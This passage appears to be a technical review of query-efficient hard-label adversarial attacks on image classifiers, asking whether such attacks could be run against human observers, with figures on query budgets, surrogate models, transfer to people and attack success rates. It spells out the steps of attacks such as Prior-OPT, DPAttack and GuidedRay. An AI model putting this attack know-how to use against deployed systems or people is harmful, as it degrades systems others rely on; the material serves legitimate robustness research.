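At 40 trials per threshold, 1,000 trials measure the boundary distance along 25 directions. Measuring 150,528 directions would take six million trials, or at least 3,700 hours at 2.2 seconds per trial.

An attacker doesn't need to measure every direction, but even 25 perfect measurements would give little information about the best one. If the boundary is flat and the 25 directions are at right angles to one another, each exact threshold shows how far the best direction leans towards the one measured. Combining all 25 gives an estimate whose alignment with the best direction is √(25/150,528) ≈ 0.013.

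If the attacker instead used the 1,000 trials for single probes, with 25% of the answers wrong, the alignment would be 0.032. The staircases would match single probes only if about 40% of the single-probe answers were wrong. Halving the number of trials per threshold to 20 would raise the staircases' alignment only to 0.018. Sign-OPT's advantage over OPT also came from using single probes.

Many of the 25 thresholds might not exist. If the nearest point on a flat boundary is at a distance of 3, a typical random line reaches the boundary only after a distance of about 1,160. The distance from an all-black image to an all-white one is 388, so the line would leave the range of possible images long before it reached the boundary.

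A staircase is more useful once the attacker has a promising direction. Forty trials, or 4% of a 1,000-trial budget, can then show roughly how far along that direction a person's answer changes. HopSkipJump makes six binary searches in its first 1,000 queries, so replacing them all with staircases would take 240 trials.

### Adaptivity and dimension

Research on active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples people label, points to the same limit. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so learning one from labels means finding the direction perpendicular to that boundary. In *Revisiting Perceptron*, Yan and Zhang (2017) studied how many labels this takes when the examples are spread evenly over a sphere in n dimensions.

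Let r be the share of examples on which the learned boundary disagrees with the true one. It equals the angle between the two directions divided by 180 degrees. Ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the number of labels needed is

- about n/r for a learner that takes examples as they come
- about n · ln(1/r) for a learner that chooses which examples to label.

These label counts are 100n and 4.6n for an r of 1%, and 10,000n and 9.2n for an r of 0.01%. A learner that chooses its examples needs far fewer labels for high precision, but both counts remain proportional to n.

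If each label can flip with probability up to ν, a learner that chooses its examples needs n · ln(1/r)/(1 − 2ν)² labels. Noise multiplies the count by 1/(1 − 2ν)², as it does for random probes, and Yan and Zhang prove that no method can do much better. Their algorithm works in rounds, and each round halves the remaining angle by using labels for examples near the current guess. With 25% flips and n = 150,528 dimensions, each round takes n/(1 − 2ν)², or about 600,000, labels, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

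Their lower bound applies when r is below about 8%, which corresponds to an angle of 14 degrees. After 1,000 noise-free probes of a large image, an attacker's direction is still 86 degrees from the best one. The large savings come only when the direction is already good, and a human-scale budget doesn't get that far.

If only a few of the 150,528 values mattered, an attacker might gain more from adapting its queries, because it could find those values first and then concentrate on them. *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport, 2011) tests this idea mathematically. In its setting, an experimenter estimates a list of n numbers, of which only k are not zero. Each of m measurements returns a weighted sum of the numbers plus normally distributed noise with variance σ². The total size of the weights is limited, but the experimenter may choose them based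 on earlier results.

If the experimenter fixes all the weights in advance, the average squared error is at best proportional to (k/m) · log(n/k) · σ². With adaptive weights, it is at least about (1/7) · (k/m) · σ² in the worst case when k is large. Adaptivity can therefore remove little more than the logarithmic factor, which is about 7 for k = 100 relevant values out of n = 150,528. If the experimenter could find the relevant values with half the measurements and spend the other half on them, the error would fall by a factor of about 750 beyond the saving from removing the logarithm.

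The hope fails because, in the hardest cases, the relevant values are barely above the noise, and the experimenter has used up the budget by the time they are found. More computing power doesn't help. Noisy yes/no answers that depend only on the sign of such a measurement can't do better, because they contain less information than the measurement itself.

Arias-Castro and colleagues note, however, that adaptivity helps a great deal when the relevant values are large, because the experimenter can find them early. *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation* (2012) likewise describes the gains as sometimes, but not always, significant. An attacker would therefore benefit most from adaptivity if a few changes had strong effects on people's answers.

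### Thresholds in several dimensions

Adaptive methods work best when stimuli vary in a few ways and performance changes smoothly between similar stimuli. Each response then also gives information about similar stimuli. AEPsych, an open-source program for adaptive experiments, uses this smoothness by fitting a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes a smooth surface without specifying its shape.

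*Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham, Guan and colleagues, 2022) compared seven adaptive rules for choosing the next stimulus with spreading the stimuli evenly in advance. All seven did better than even spreading with two dimensions, but three did worse with eight. Those three kept choosing extreme stimuli, where the model was most uncertain, even though responses there gave little information about the rest of the surface. In a test with six dimensions, one of them placed 99% of its trials near an edge, compared with 47% for even spreading.

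Rules that considered how an answer would affect the whole surface did best, including in a more realistic test based on a person's vision. For that test, one of the researchers gave 1,000 responses to moving striped patterns that varied in eight ways, including contrast, size, orientation and position. The team fitted a model to these responses and used it to simulate an observer for all the rules, so no person completed the adaptive versions.

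Yes/no answers make this kind of search difficult because they are so noisy. At a threshold of 75% correct, a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.43, almost as large as the 0.5 range from guessing to perfect performance. An attacker's task is somewhat easier because they need to find only one suitable point on the boundary rather than map the whole boundary.

The most impressive result with people comes from colour vision. In *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2026) showed eight participants three objects at a time, two of them the same colour, and asked them to pick the odd one out. The colours came from a plane of equal brightness, so each of the two colours in a trial could vary in two dimensions, and the experiment covered four in total.

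Each participant completed about 6,000 trials for the map. AEPsych spread the first 900 evenly and chose the other 5,100 based on the participant's earlier answers. The researchers then fitted a second model, which assumes that the noise in a person's colour perception varies smoothly across the plane. They could use this model to calculate the threshold around any colour in any direction.

To check the map, each participant completed another 6,000 trials using the method of constant stimuli, enough to measure only 25 directions at 240 trials each. The two methods' confidence intervals overlapped for 22 to 25 of those directions, depending on the participant, and the average correlation between their thresholds was 0.84. The complete four-dimensional map had required the same number of trials and was similarly accurate.

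That saving depends on the smoothness assumption. When Hong and colleagues assumed too much smoothness, the model missed real differences between colours, and when they assumed too little, the estimates became unstable. *NEST* (Bruin, Kosinka and Tursun, 2024) replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network, partly because how to choose the Gaussian process's smoothness assumption is not always clear. Another option is to build in known facts about the task, as *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (2025) does for experiments on 3D displays that would otherwise take hundreds or thousands of trials.

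Three numbers describe the noise in a person's perception around each colour in the plane, but the same description for an image of 150,528 values would need about 11 billion. Hong and colleagues expect their method to extend to the full three-dimensional range of colours on their display, which would mean six dimensions instead of four. Such methods would help an attacker only if a few dimensions chosen in advance contained a direction that changes what people see.

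## Smaller search spaces, surrogate models and pooled observers

One person can't give many more answers than the experiments above collected, so an attacker has to reduce the number needed from each person. The attacker can search only a few kinds of change, start from a direction computed with a surrogate network, or spread the questions over many people.

### Searching k dimensions

If the attacker only makes changes that lie in a subspace, meaning mixtures of k chosen patterns, k replaces n in the alignment formula. With 1,000 noise-free answers, the alignment is 0.93 for k = 100 and 0.62 for k = 1,000. If 25% of the answers are wrong, these values fall to 0.78 and 0.37.

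These are alignments with the best direction inside the subspace. The true best direction, w, usually lies partly outside it. The overall alignment is the alignment inside the subspace multiplied by the length of w's projection onto the subspace, which runs from 0 to 1. For a randomly chosen subspace, this length is about √(k/n).

| Search space | Share of w it contains | Alignment within it | Overall alignment |
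|---|---|---|---|
| All 150,528 dimensions | 1 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| 1,000 random patterns | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.051 |
| 100 random patterns | 0.026 | 0.93 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 good patterns | 0.5 (illustrative) | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 100 good patterns | 0.3 (illustrative) | 0.93 | 0.28 |

Searching a random subspace works worse than searching the full space. With 1,000 answers, a subspace spanned by 100 patterns must contain at least 7% of w to beat the full search, and one spanned by 1,000 patterns must contain at least 10%.

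A good subspace also reduces guessing when the target is a person. In the made-up example above, a random change of ℓ2 length 19.4 in the full space moved the image by only a sixth of a just-noticeable difference (JND). If the attacker spreads the same length over 100 patterns that contain half of w, the typical movement is 19.4 × 0.5/√100 ≈ 0.97, or about three JNDs, so far fewer of the answers would be guesses.

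Choosing the patterns is the hard part. For networks, low frequencies are a reasonable guess. Two hard-label attacks, SurFree and Triangle Attack, search a subspace built from the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Ma and colleagues ran both against a vision transformer. After 2,000 queries, the mean ℓ2 distance was 12.1 for Triangle Attack, 19.0 for SurFree and 19.4 for HopSkipJump. After 10,000 queries, SurFree's distance was 6.3, larger than HopSkipJump's 5.6. This could be because the subspace leaves out part of w, but the attacks also differ in other ways.

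Low frequencies may suit people less well. Elsayed and colleagues looked through their experiment's images and noticed that many of the changes disrupted or strengthened the edges of objects, often with medium-frequency ripples running across the edge. Using a formal measure, Veerabadran and colleagues found that people shown two altered versions of a picture tended to prefer the one whose perturbation contained stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16. Patterns that follow a photograph's own edges might therefore contain more of a person's w than smooth waves do.

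A subspace can also be too small. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network in two ways, each with 720 queries per image. One attack changed 1,024 pixels separately, and the other set three numbers that darkened the red, green and blue of the whole image. Both attacks succeeded on every test image, but the average change was about 1% with separate pixels and 17% with the three colour settings.

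### Searching inside an image generator

An image generator turns a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. Searching over latent vectors is another way to avoid searching over pixels, with the advantage that nearly every candidate image contains something like an object.

Reznik and colleagues generated pictures that two networks classify differently. Their generator, BigGAN, takes 128 numbers that control the picture's details, and they added two that set the mix between two classes, such as lion and race car. They searched these 130 dimensions with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. Each batch held 22 candidates and a run could last 500 batches, so one run could require up to 11,000 pictures. At 2.2 to 3.5 seconds a trial, a person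 would need about 7 to 11 hours to judge them all.

The networks' probabilities guided that search, and people saw only the finished pictures. But CMA-ES just needs a ranking of the candidates, which people can also provide.

Established methods let people direct a search like this. In Gibbs sampling with people, a participant moves a slider that changes one dimension and stops where the picture best fits a description. The next participant starts from that result and adjusts another dimension. In programs that evolve faces, the user picks from an array the faces closest to the one they remember, and the program generates new faces from those.

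These searches usually produce a new image rather than a small perturbation of an existing one. They typically start from a random latent vector, and nothing keeps the result near a particular photograph. A step in latent space can change the outline, colours and background at once. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, put the typical ℓ2 distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130, more than four times the limit of 30 that they set for most of their perturbations. If people call the resulting picture a dog, they haven't misclassified a perturbed photograph of a cat, because the search didn't start from one. To turn the search into an attack, the experimenter would have to start from the latent vector of a given photograph and reject every candidate more than ε from that photograph, which might leave few images to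 search.

Salamati and colleagues searched near a given image and used a person's judgments to guide the search, but the target was still a network. CMA-ES generated altered copies of the image. The program blacked out every copy that the network still classified correctly, and the person picked those that looked most like the original from the rest. The person's choices replaced the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm as the measure of a change's size.

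The person made few choices. In the shortest version, they picked 5 images out of up to 20, three times. In the longest, they picked 2 out of 4, 180 times. There are 15,504 ways to pick 5 images out of 20, so three rounds give at most 42 bits of information, and 180 rounds of picking 2 out of 4 give at most 465.

An attack on a person would reverse these roles. A computer can calculate the size of a change without any human trials, and the person would pick the copies that look most like the target class. This task is harder for the person. People can usually say which of several fuzzy copies is closest to the original, but small random changes to a photograph of a cat may all look equally unlike a dog, leaving the person to guess. Salamati and colleagues could also see from the network's labels, immediately and without noise, whether an image had succeeded. With a person as the target, the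 attacker would need repeated naming trials to find that out.

### Starting from a surrogate

An attacker can compute a surrogate model's gradient without asking the target anything. The difficulty is knowing how much to trust it, because the surrogate's best direction may be a poor guide to the target's. Prior-OPT, the stronger of the two attacks by Ma and colleagues at small budgets, uses a few queries to find out. With one surrogate, a round goes as follows:

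1. On the surrogate, the attacker finds the boundary along the current direction and calculates which way to turn to bring it closer. This suggested turn is called a prior, and it costs no queries.
2. The attacker draws random vectors at right angles to the prior, tests each with one query as in Sign-OPT, and adds them up into a single second suggestion.
3. The attacker turns slightly towards each suggestion in turn and measures the target's boundary distance there with a binary search.
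4. The attacker combines the two suggestions, giving more weight to the one that changed the distance more.

A useless prior barely changes the distance, so it gets almost no weight. For one prior with alignment α and q test vectors in total, the average squared alignment of the combined direction is roughly

α² + (1 − α²) · 0.64q/n.

For an image of 150,528 values, a prior with an alignment of 0.1 is as useful as about 2,400 random probes, and one with an alignment of 0.3 is as useful as about 23,000. An attacker with the original photograph, a surrogate model and some computing time can therefore avoid more queries than the number of trials most people complete in an entire psychophysics experiment.

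Surrogates that resembled the target saved many queries in practice. On ResNet-101, Sign-OPT reached a mean ℓ2 distance of 21.2 after 2,000 queries, while Prior-OPT reached 7.1 with one surrogate and 5.4 with five. Sign-OPT needed between 5,000 and 8,000 queries to reach 7.1.

The gains from a surrogate were small when it didn't resemble the target model. Against the vision transformer, a ResNet-50 surrogate lowered the distance after 2,000 queries only from 25.3 to 22.7. Adding a second surrogate, ConViT, itself a kind of transformer, lowered it to 11.3.

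For budgets near 1,000 queries, the Small-Query Black-Box Attack of Park and colleagues (2024) did even better on this target. It also mixes a surrogate's suggestion into the search, but Park and colleagues chose the suggestion's weight by experiment, whereas Prior-OPT recalculates it in every round. In Ma and colleagues' tests with ConViT as the surrogate, Park and colleagues' attack reached a mean distance of 12.9 after 1,000 queries. HopSkipJump was at 37.8 after the same number, and needed between 2,000 and 5,000 queries to reach 12.9. By 5,000 queries, Prior-OPT with both surrogates had overtaken Park and colleagues' attack, with a mean distance of 4.9 compared with 6.2.

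The attacker can also use the surrogate only to choose the starting point, by running a full white-box attack on it and starting the search in the direction that attack finds. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, this reduced Prior-OPT's distance on the vision transformer from 42.8 to 29.1 after 1,000 queries. The difference had almost vanished after 10,000 queries, but that is far more than a human-scale budget allows.

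Prior-OPT could in principle run on a person, with staircases in place of the binary searches. With five surrogates and no random vectors, each round needs six thresholds, one for the current direction and one for a slight turn towards each surrogate's prior. At 40 trials per threshold, a round takes 240 trials, so a budget of 1,000 allows four rounds. The turns couldn't be very slight, however, because the difference between two such thresholds has a standard error of about 0.41 JND, and a turn that changes the distance by less than this couldn't be reliably told apart from one that has no effect.

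Whether this is worth trying depends on α, the alignment between a network's best direction and a person's. The best evidence about α comes from experiments that show people images made using only networks.

### Images that transfer from networks to people

An adversarial image made for one model transfers if it also affects another model or a person. Searching for the image on a model uses no human answers, so every human trial can go into measuring the image's effect on people.

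Elsayed and colleagues made the first thorough attempt. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding a layer to each that blurs the outer parts of the picture as the human eye does. They aimed to make people mistake cats for dogs, spiders for snakes, broccoli for cabbage, and the reverse, using changes of 32 brightness steps in the brief, masked presentations described earlier.

A change of this size could cause errors just by spoiling the picture, so the researchers also tested the same perturbations upside down. Flipping them kept their size and texture but made them almost harmless to networks. The later paper by Veerabadran and colleagues on the same experiment reports that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. Observers could take part in up to three of the category pairs, and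 accuracy was lower with the upright version in only 61 of the 91 combinations of observer and pair.

In another test, observers had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they saw an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog" and had to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the intended class more than half the time in all three pairs, so the perturbations caused errors and also biased answers towards that class. The bias was clear in quick answers but not statistically significant in the slowest third.

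The effect also appeared in a follow-up with no time limit, where 50 people confused cats and dogs in 13.5% of the altered images, compared with 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues caution that changes of 32 steps may simply hide parts of the animal that matter, and that the upside-down version may hide different parts.

Their own experiments used much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 steps, and people could look for as long as they liked. In the most convincing one, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, for instance one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks they had to pick the more cat-like version and in others the more truck-like one. Their choices depended on the question, which wouldn't have happened if they had just been picking the less damaged picture. Averaged over all sizes of change, people picked the intended version 5 to 7 percentage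 points more often than chance.

At 2 steps, people picked it 52% of the time, while a network that had played no part in making the images picked it 85% of the time. It takes about 4,900 answers to distinguish a 52% preference from chance, at the 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment could do this because it collected about 37,000 answers in total. An attacker working with one person could not have confirmed that a single such perturbation had any effect, let alone used the answers to improve it. Even at 16 steps, people made few mistakes when asked to name a single altered image.

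The largest effects come from an adversarially trained surrogate. Gaziv and colleagues made their perturbations with a ResNet-50 trained this way with an ℓ2 limit of 3, and they allowed changes of up to 30. They had estimated that changes this small would not affect people if the direction were random. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds without a mask and chose among nine categories such as dog, frog and insect.

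At the full size of 30, people gave a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the changes targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size had almost no effect when they came from a standard ResNet-50 or from blending in a real photograph of the target category. Follow-up tests with viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds gave similar results, so the effect doesn't depend on showing the image only briefly.

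| Experiment | People | Largest change | Viewing time | Effect | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 38 | ℓ∞, 32 steps | 63–71 ms, masked | Error rate 4–9 points higher | Same change upside down |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, two target classes | 389 | ℓ∞, 2 steps | Unlimited | Intended version chosen 52% of the time | 50% by chance |
| Gaziv and colleagues, untargeted | 119 in all | ℓ2, 30 | 200 ms, no mask | Original category lost about 90% of the time | Almost no effect with a standard network |
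| Gaziv and colleagues, targeted | 119 in all | ℓ2, 30 | 200 ms, no mask | Target chosen 60% of the time | About 11% by chance |

On the 256 × 256 images that Veerabadran and colleagues used, changing every value by 16 steps gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 28. Their perturbations at that limit were therefore similar in overall size to those of Gaziv and colleagues, but only those of Gaziv and colleagues regularly changed the name people gave to the picture. The choice of surrogate seems to explain most of this difference, since Gaziv and colleagues saw the same gap between standard and adversarially trained networks in their own experiment.

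These results also show how much a surrogate can reduce the number of answers needed from people. Suppose that a person's boundary is flat and lies at a distance of 15 from a photograph, half of the limit Gaziv and colleagues allowed. Random probes in the full space would then need about 79,000 noise-free answers to find a change of length 30 that crosses it. The adversarially trained network needed no human answers to find changes that worked on most pictures.

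Directions from such networks can also make pictures easier to recognise. *L-WISE* used adversarially trained networks to strengthen the correct category in animal pictures.

 In *L-WISE* (2024), people's accuracy rose as the allowed ℓ2 change grew, while ordinary adjustments to lighting and contrast brought no such gain.

Very small images are vulnerable too. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their most robust CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 8 brightness steps, then showed the attacked images to people in a small study. They estimate that people gave the original label for only about 90% of these images. They attribute the other 10% to the attack, which they think changed what those images show. Researchers disagree about whether such cases count as human errors.

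However, adversarial training doesn't always make a network a reliable stand-in for a person. In 2026, Reznik and colleagues made pictures on which pairs of adversarially trained networks disagreed, and 60 people chose between the two networks' answers. Each choice had to match exactly one of the two, so the average match rate had to be 50%. One network could still have matched people much better than the others, but the four scored between 48.6% and 51.3%. Even when all ten people who judged a picture agreed, no network did clearly better than chance.

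Seventeen other robust networks not used to make the pictures matched individual people 67% of the time on average. A search that optimizes heavily against one surrogate therefore seems to find that surrogate's own quirks, along with whatever it shares with people. Attacking several networks at once should help, because their quirks differ. Elsayed and colleagues give an informal example in which a picture of a cat looked less and less like a dog as they reduced the number of networks attacked from ten to one.

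### Pooling answers from many people

The simplest way to pool observers is to divide the search on a single photograph among them. If 50 people each answer 100 questions, they supply 5,000 answers, and nobody has to look at the photograph for hours.

A more radical approach also changes the photograph on every trial. In *You Only Query Once*, Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021) looked for a universal perturbation, a single change that makes a network misclassify most images. They wanted to avoid sending many near-identical queries, which a defender could easily notice. In a human experiment, the same design would stop observers from answering from memory.

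Their search had only 27 dimensions, three colour values for each pixel of a 3 × 3 tile that was repeated across the whole image. CMA-ES generated candidate tiles, added each one to a fresh batch of photographs, and ranked the tiles by average loss, a measure of the network's error. After one query on each of 40,000 ImageNet photographs, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, the best tile fooled ResNet-50 on 67% of new images that the network classified correctly without the tile. The figure was between 61% and 72% for three other networks, but only 22% for Inception-v3.

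Forty people could answer 40,000 questions in about an hour each or less. But this attack is score-based because it computes its loss from the network's scores, and people would return only labels. An experimenter would have to rank tiles by how many mistakes each one caused. If one tile raises the error rate from 5% to 6%, detecting the difference as reliably as in the example above takes about 8,000 answers per tile. A repeated tile also can't follow the edges of objects, which seem to matter to people.

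Smaller budgets and harder goals gave much weaker results, even when the model returned scores. On handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, the success rate was 15% after 500 queries and 50% after 1,000. To get ImageNet photographs classified as one chosen class, Willmott and colleagues had to enlarge the tile to 1,200 dimensions, and 40 million queries succeeded on only 21% of images.

All pooling assumes that a change which moves one person's answers moves other people's answers the same way. A simple model shows how much agreement it needs. Suppose that the best directions of any two people have an alignment of ρ, and that whatever they don't share differs at random. The shared part then has a length of √ρ in each person's direction, and a pooled search can't get closer than that to any individual:

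- if ρ = 0.5, the highest possible alignment with one person is 0.71
- if ρ = 0.1, it is 0.32.

Both are far above the 0.065 that one person's 1,000 noise-free answers would give in the full space. Pooling could therefore be worthwhile even if people agree only weakly, as long as there are enough answers to find the part they share. The same reasoning applies to photographs when the attacker wants a universal perturbation, so searching for one requires agreement between images as well as between people.

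People also differ in where they place the boundary between two categories. If half the observers switch from "cat" to "dog" early along a line between the two and half switch late, the pooled psychometric function is flatter than each individual's. When thresholds vary between people as much as one person's judgements vary from trial to trial, the pooled curve is about 0.7 times as steep at its centre as an individual's, and the attacker needs about twice as many answers to locate that centre.

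Two people gave the same answer 81% of the time on the generated pictures used by Reznik and colleagues. We would expect this rate if everyone shared the same underlying answer but departed from it at random on about 10% of trials. In that case, 1,000 pooled answers would be equivalent to about 630 answers without these random errors. The majority view of nine other people predicted a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time, and about 93% of the time when that person felt certain.

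Judgements of similarity were fairly consistent too. Salamati and colleagues asked 20 people to pick the 5 images most like an original from up to 20 altered copies. By their measure, a person's selection differed from the group's average by less than one image.

Agreement about clearly visible objects or overall similarity doesn't guarantee agreement about subtle perturbations, for which the evidence is more mixed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often anticipate the label a machine will give to an adversarial image, for images as different as television static and photographs of objects. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes the extent of this ability. In its experiments, the match between people and networks was weak, varied greatly between participants, and fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled the choice of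 images and answer options. Veerabadran and colleagues found some images that biased separate groups of people in the same direction, though not equally strongly.

Both pooling and transfer would miss a weakness that only one person has. Pooling averages out that person's unusual answers, and a surrogate network has no information about them. Reznik and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that each person's visual system may have its own adversarial weaknesses, and note that these could stay hidden because individual observers are so hard to target. Gaziv and colleagues likewise leave open which of the changes they found work on everybody and which work only on some people. To find a personal weakness, an attacker would have to go back to querying a single observer, who can give only a limited number of answers.

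## Attack success rates between 50 and 5,000 queries

In the experiments described above, one observer could answer 50 questions in a few minutes and 1,000 in about an hour, while 5,000 took several sessions or a group of people. Researchers have measured how often attacks on networks succeed with 50 to 5,000 queries.

### Untargeted attacks on standard networks

DPAttack, which Liu and colleagues designed for budgets below 100 queries, has the highest success rates after few queries. They ran it and several older attacks on ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps. The table shows the percentage of 200 images on which each attack succeeded.

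| Query budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 55.0 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 49.5 | 66.0 |
| 200 | 17.5 | 51.0 | 71.0 | 75.0 |
| 500 | 20.5 | 70.5 | 87.5 | 92.0 |
| 1,000 | 20.5 | 89.5 | 93.5 | 97.5 |
| 5,000 | 21.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With 200 images, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for a rate near 50% and about 2 points for one near 97.5%. DPAttack's lead over ADBA shrinks from 32.5 points at 50 queries to 4 points at 1,000.

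The HopSkipJump column probably understates the attack's performance. Its success rate there hardly changes between 500 and 5,000 queries, but *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* reports that its mean ℓ2 distance on another ImageNet network fell from 44.5 after 2,000 queries to 11.7 after 10,000. HopSkipJump's designers also reported much better results. Liu and colleagues changed the number of probes per round because the attack can't succeed with fewer than 100 queries at the default of 100 probes, and this change may have made it less effective at larger budgets.

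Success also depends on the network. At 50 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 65% of images with RegNet, 30% with the vision transformer ViT-B/32, and 18.5% with ConvNeXt, Swin V2 and DeiT. At 500 queries, the rates for these and four other ImageNet networks ranged from 62% to 92%. On a large version of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the rate was 39.5% at 50 queries and 78.5% at 1,000. Against four commercial image-labelling services, DPAttack succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, and the successful attacks took a median of 21 to 23 queries.

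A tighter limit lowers these rates considerably. In tests with 1,000 queries on DenseNet-121, RayS succeeded on 86.5% of images at a limit of 0.05 (Liu and colleagues) and 67.6% at 0.03 (Yuan and colleagues). Liu and colleagues also tried an ℓ2 limit of 5, which allows a change of about three brightness steps if the attacker spreads it evenly across the image. Under this limit, DPAttack succeeded against ResNet-50 on 18% of images within 100 queries, 44.5% within 1,000 and 63.5% within 5,000.

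Surrogate models can reduce this difficulty. *Improving the Convergence Rate* reports attacks on another version of CLIP with an ℓ2 limit of about 12 for a 224 × 224 image. Within 2,000 queries, ARS-OPT succeeded on 16% of images without a surrogate, and a variant that used two surrogates succeeded on 49%.

### Why DPAttack succeeds so early

DPAttack spends its first queries choosing a good starting pattern, and only then begins to search for improvements:

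1. The attacker generates random noise with the photograph's own mix of frequencies, as described earlier, here measured in small square blocks. They keep only the signs of the noise, so that every colour value goes up or down by the same amount. This step takes no queries.
2. The attacker repeats the first step with several block sizes and queries the resulting patterns at the same distance from the photograph. If any of them changes the label, the attacker drops those that don't and tries a shorter distance. If none does, the attacker tries a longer one. This takes about 15 queries on a standard network.
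3. The attacker compares the remaining pattern with one made of coloured squares, which takes about 13 queries on average, and keeps the one with the nearer boundary.
4. The attacker improves the pattern by flipping groups of signs in pairs, as in ADBA. ADBA divides the image into equal blocks, which may mix signs that are already right with signs that are wrong, so that flipping a block repairs some and spoils others. DPAttack flips whole runs of neighbouring values that share a sign. An ImageNet photograph has about 6,000 to 20,000 such runs, depending on the block size, compared with 150,528 separate values.

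Most of the early successes come from the starting pattern, which reached ResNet-50's boundary at a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.069, already close to the limit of 0.05. A version of DPAttack that uses one fixed block size and skips the second step succeeded on 37% of images within 10 queries and 51.5% within 50. More than two thirds of its successes at 50 queries therefore came within the first 10, after almost no search. The rates for this version are slightly inflated because Liu and colleagues chose the block size that did best on average in the same tests.

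Liu and colleagues also tried simple stripes that don't depend on the photograph, made by switching the sign after a fixed number of colour values. These reached the boundary at a median distance of 0.072. Their mean distance was 0.108, compared with 0.078 for the pattern derived from the photograph, so they did much worse on some images. In both patterns, neighbouring values change together. ResNet-50 seems to be generally vulnerable to such structured noise, and DPAttack benefits from this before its queries have provided much information.

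The search matters more at larger budgets. On ViT-B/32 with 500 queries, ADBA's search succeeded on 75.5% of images from its usual uniform start and on 77% from DPAttack's starting pattern. Adding DPAttack's own search raised the rate to 85.5%.

### Adversarially trained networks

Liu and colleagues repeated the test on a Wide ResNet-50 trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 (about 0.031). The rates below are for a budget of 1,000 queries.

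| ℓ∞ limit | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 26.0% | 27.0% |
| 0.05 | 45.0% | 48.5% |
| 0.08 | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| 0.10 | 85.5% | 86.5% |

DPAttack's advantage almost disappears on this network. At a limit of 0.05, its successful attacks took more queries than ADBA's, with a median of 90 compared with 58. This fits the explanation above, since adversarial training should remove much of a network's fragility to small patterns. A longer search didn't help DPAttack much. It had already succeeded on 50.5% of images within 500 queries, which matches its rate after the longer search within the margin of error.

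On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, DPAttack succeeded on 21% of images within 1,000 queries, or 22.5% with a fixed block size. Liu and colleagues don't state the perturbation limit for this test, but it was probably 0.05, because the ImageNet results they list beside it match those for 0.05.

Comparison with white-box attacks helps separate how much of this resistance comes from the network itself and how much from the attacker's limited access. Liu and colleagues took their CIFAR-10 network from RobustBench, a public collection that ranks networks by how well they withstand a standard set of mostly white-box attacks. Four WideResNets there classify 89% to 92% of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 66% to 68% after the attacks have changed them by up to 8/255. The attacks therefore succeed on 25% to 28% of the pictures that these networks normally get right. Liu and colleagues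 don't say which network they used, but if it was similar to these four, DPAttack's 21% success rate was not far below the white-box rate, although DPAttack was probably allowed to change the pictures more.

RayS came similarly close to matching a white-box attack in Chen and Gu's test on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, but it used up to 40,000 queries.

### Targeted attacks with GuidedRay

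GuidedRay, the attack by Yuan and colleagues, starts with a photograph to alter and at least one picture of the target class. The attacker rotates, crops or recolours the target picture, or adds noise to it, and notes whether each colour value is higher or lower than in the photograph. The signs of these differences give a direction in which to alter the photograph.

The attacker tests the direction with one query, at the same ℓ2 distance from the photograph as the modified target picture. If the network returns the target class, the attacker measures the distance to the boundary with a binary search and improves the direction with RayS. If not, they modify the target picture differently and try again. Varied directions are useful because similar ones tend to fail together. On CIFAR-10, at least one direction reached the target class in 73% of sets of 200 similar directions and 98% of sets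 of 200 varied directions.

Each success rate below comes from 1,000 images, with one picture of the target class per attack.

| Network and ℓ∞ limit | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard, 0.03 | 14.4% | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, 0.03 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-100, standard, 0.03 | 2.3% | 5.3% | 21.6% | 30.4% |
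| ImageNet, standard, 0.2 | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% |

CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes instead of ten. At 1,000 queries, the success rate on CIFAR-100 was about a sixth of the rate on CIFAR-10, so the number of classes can greatly affect success.

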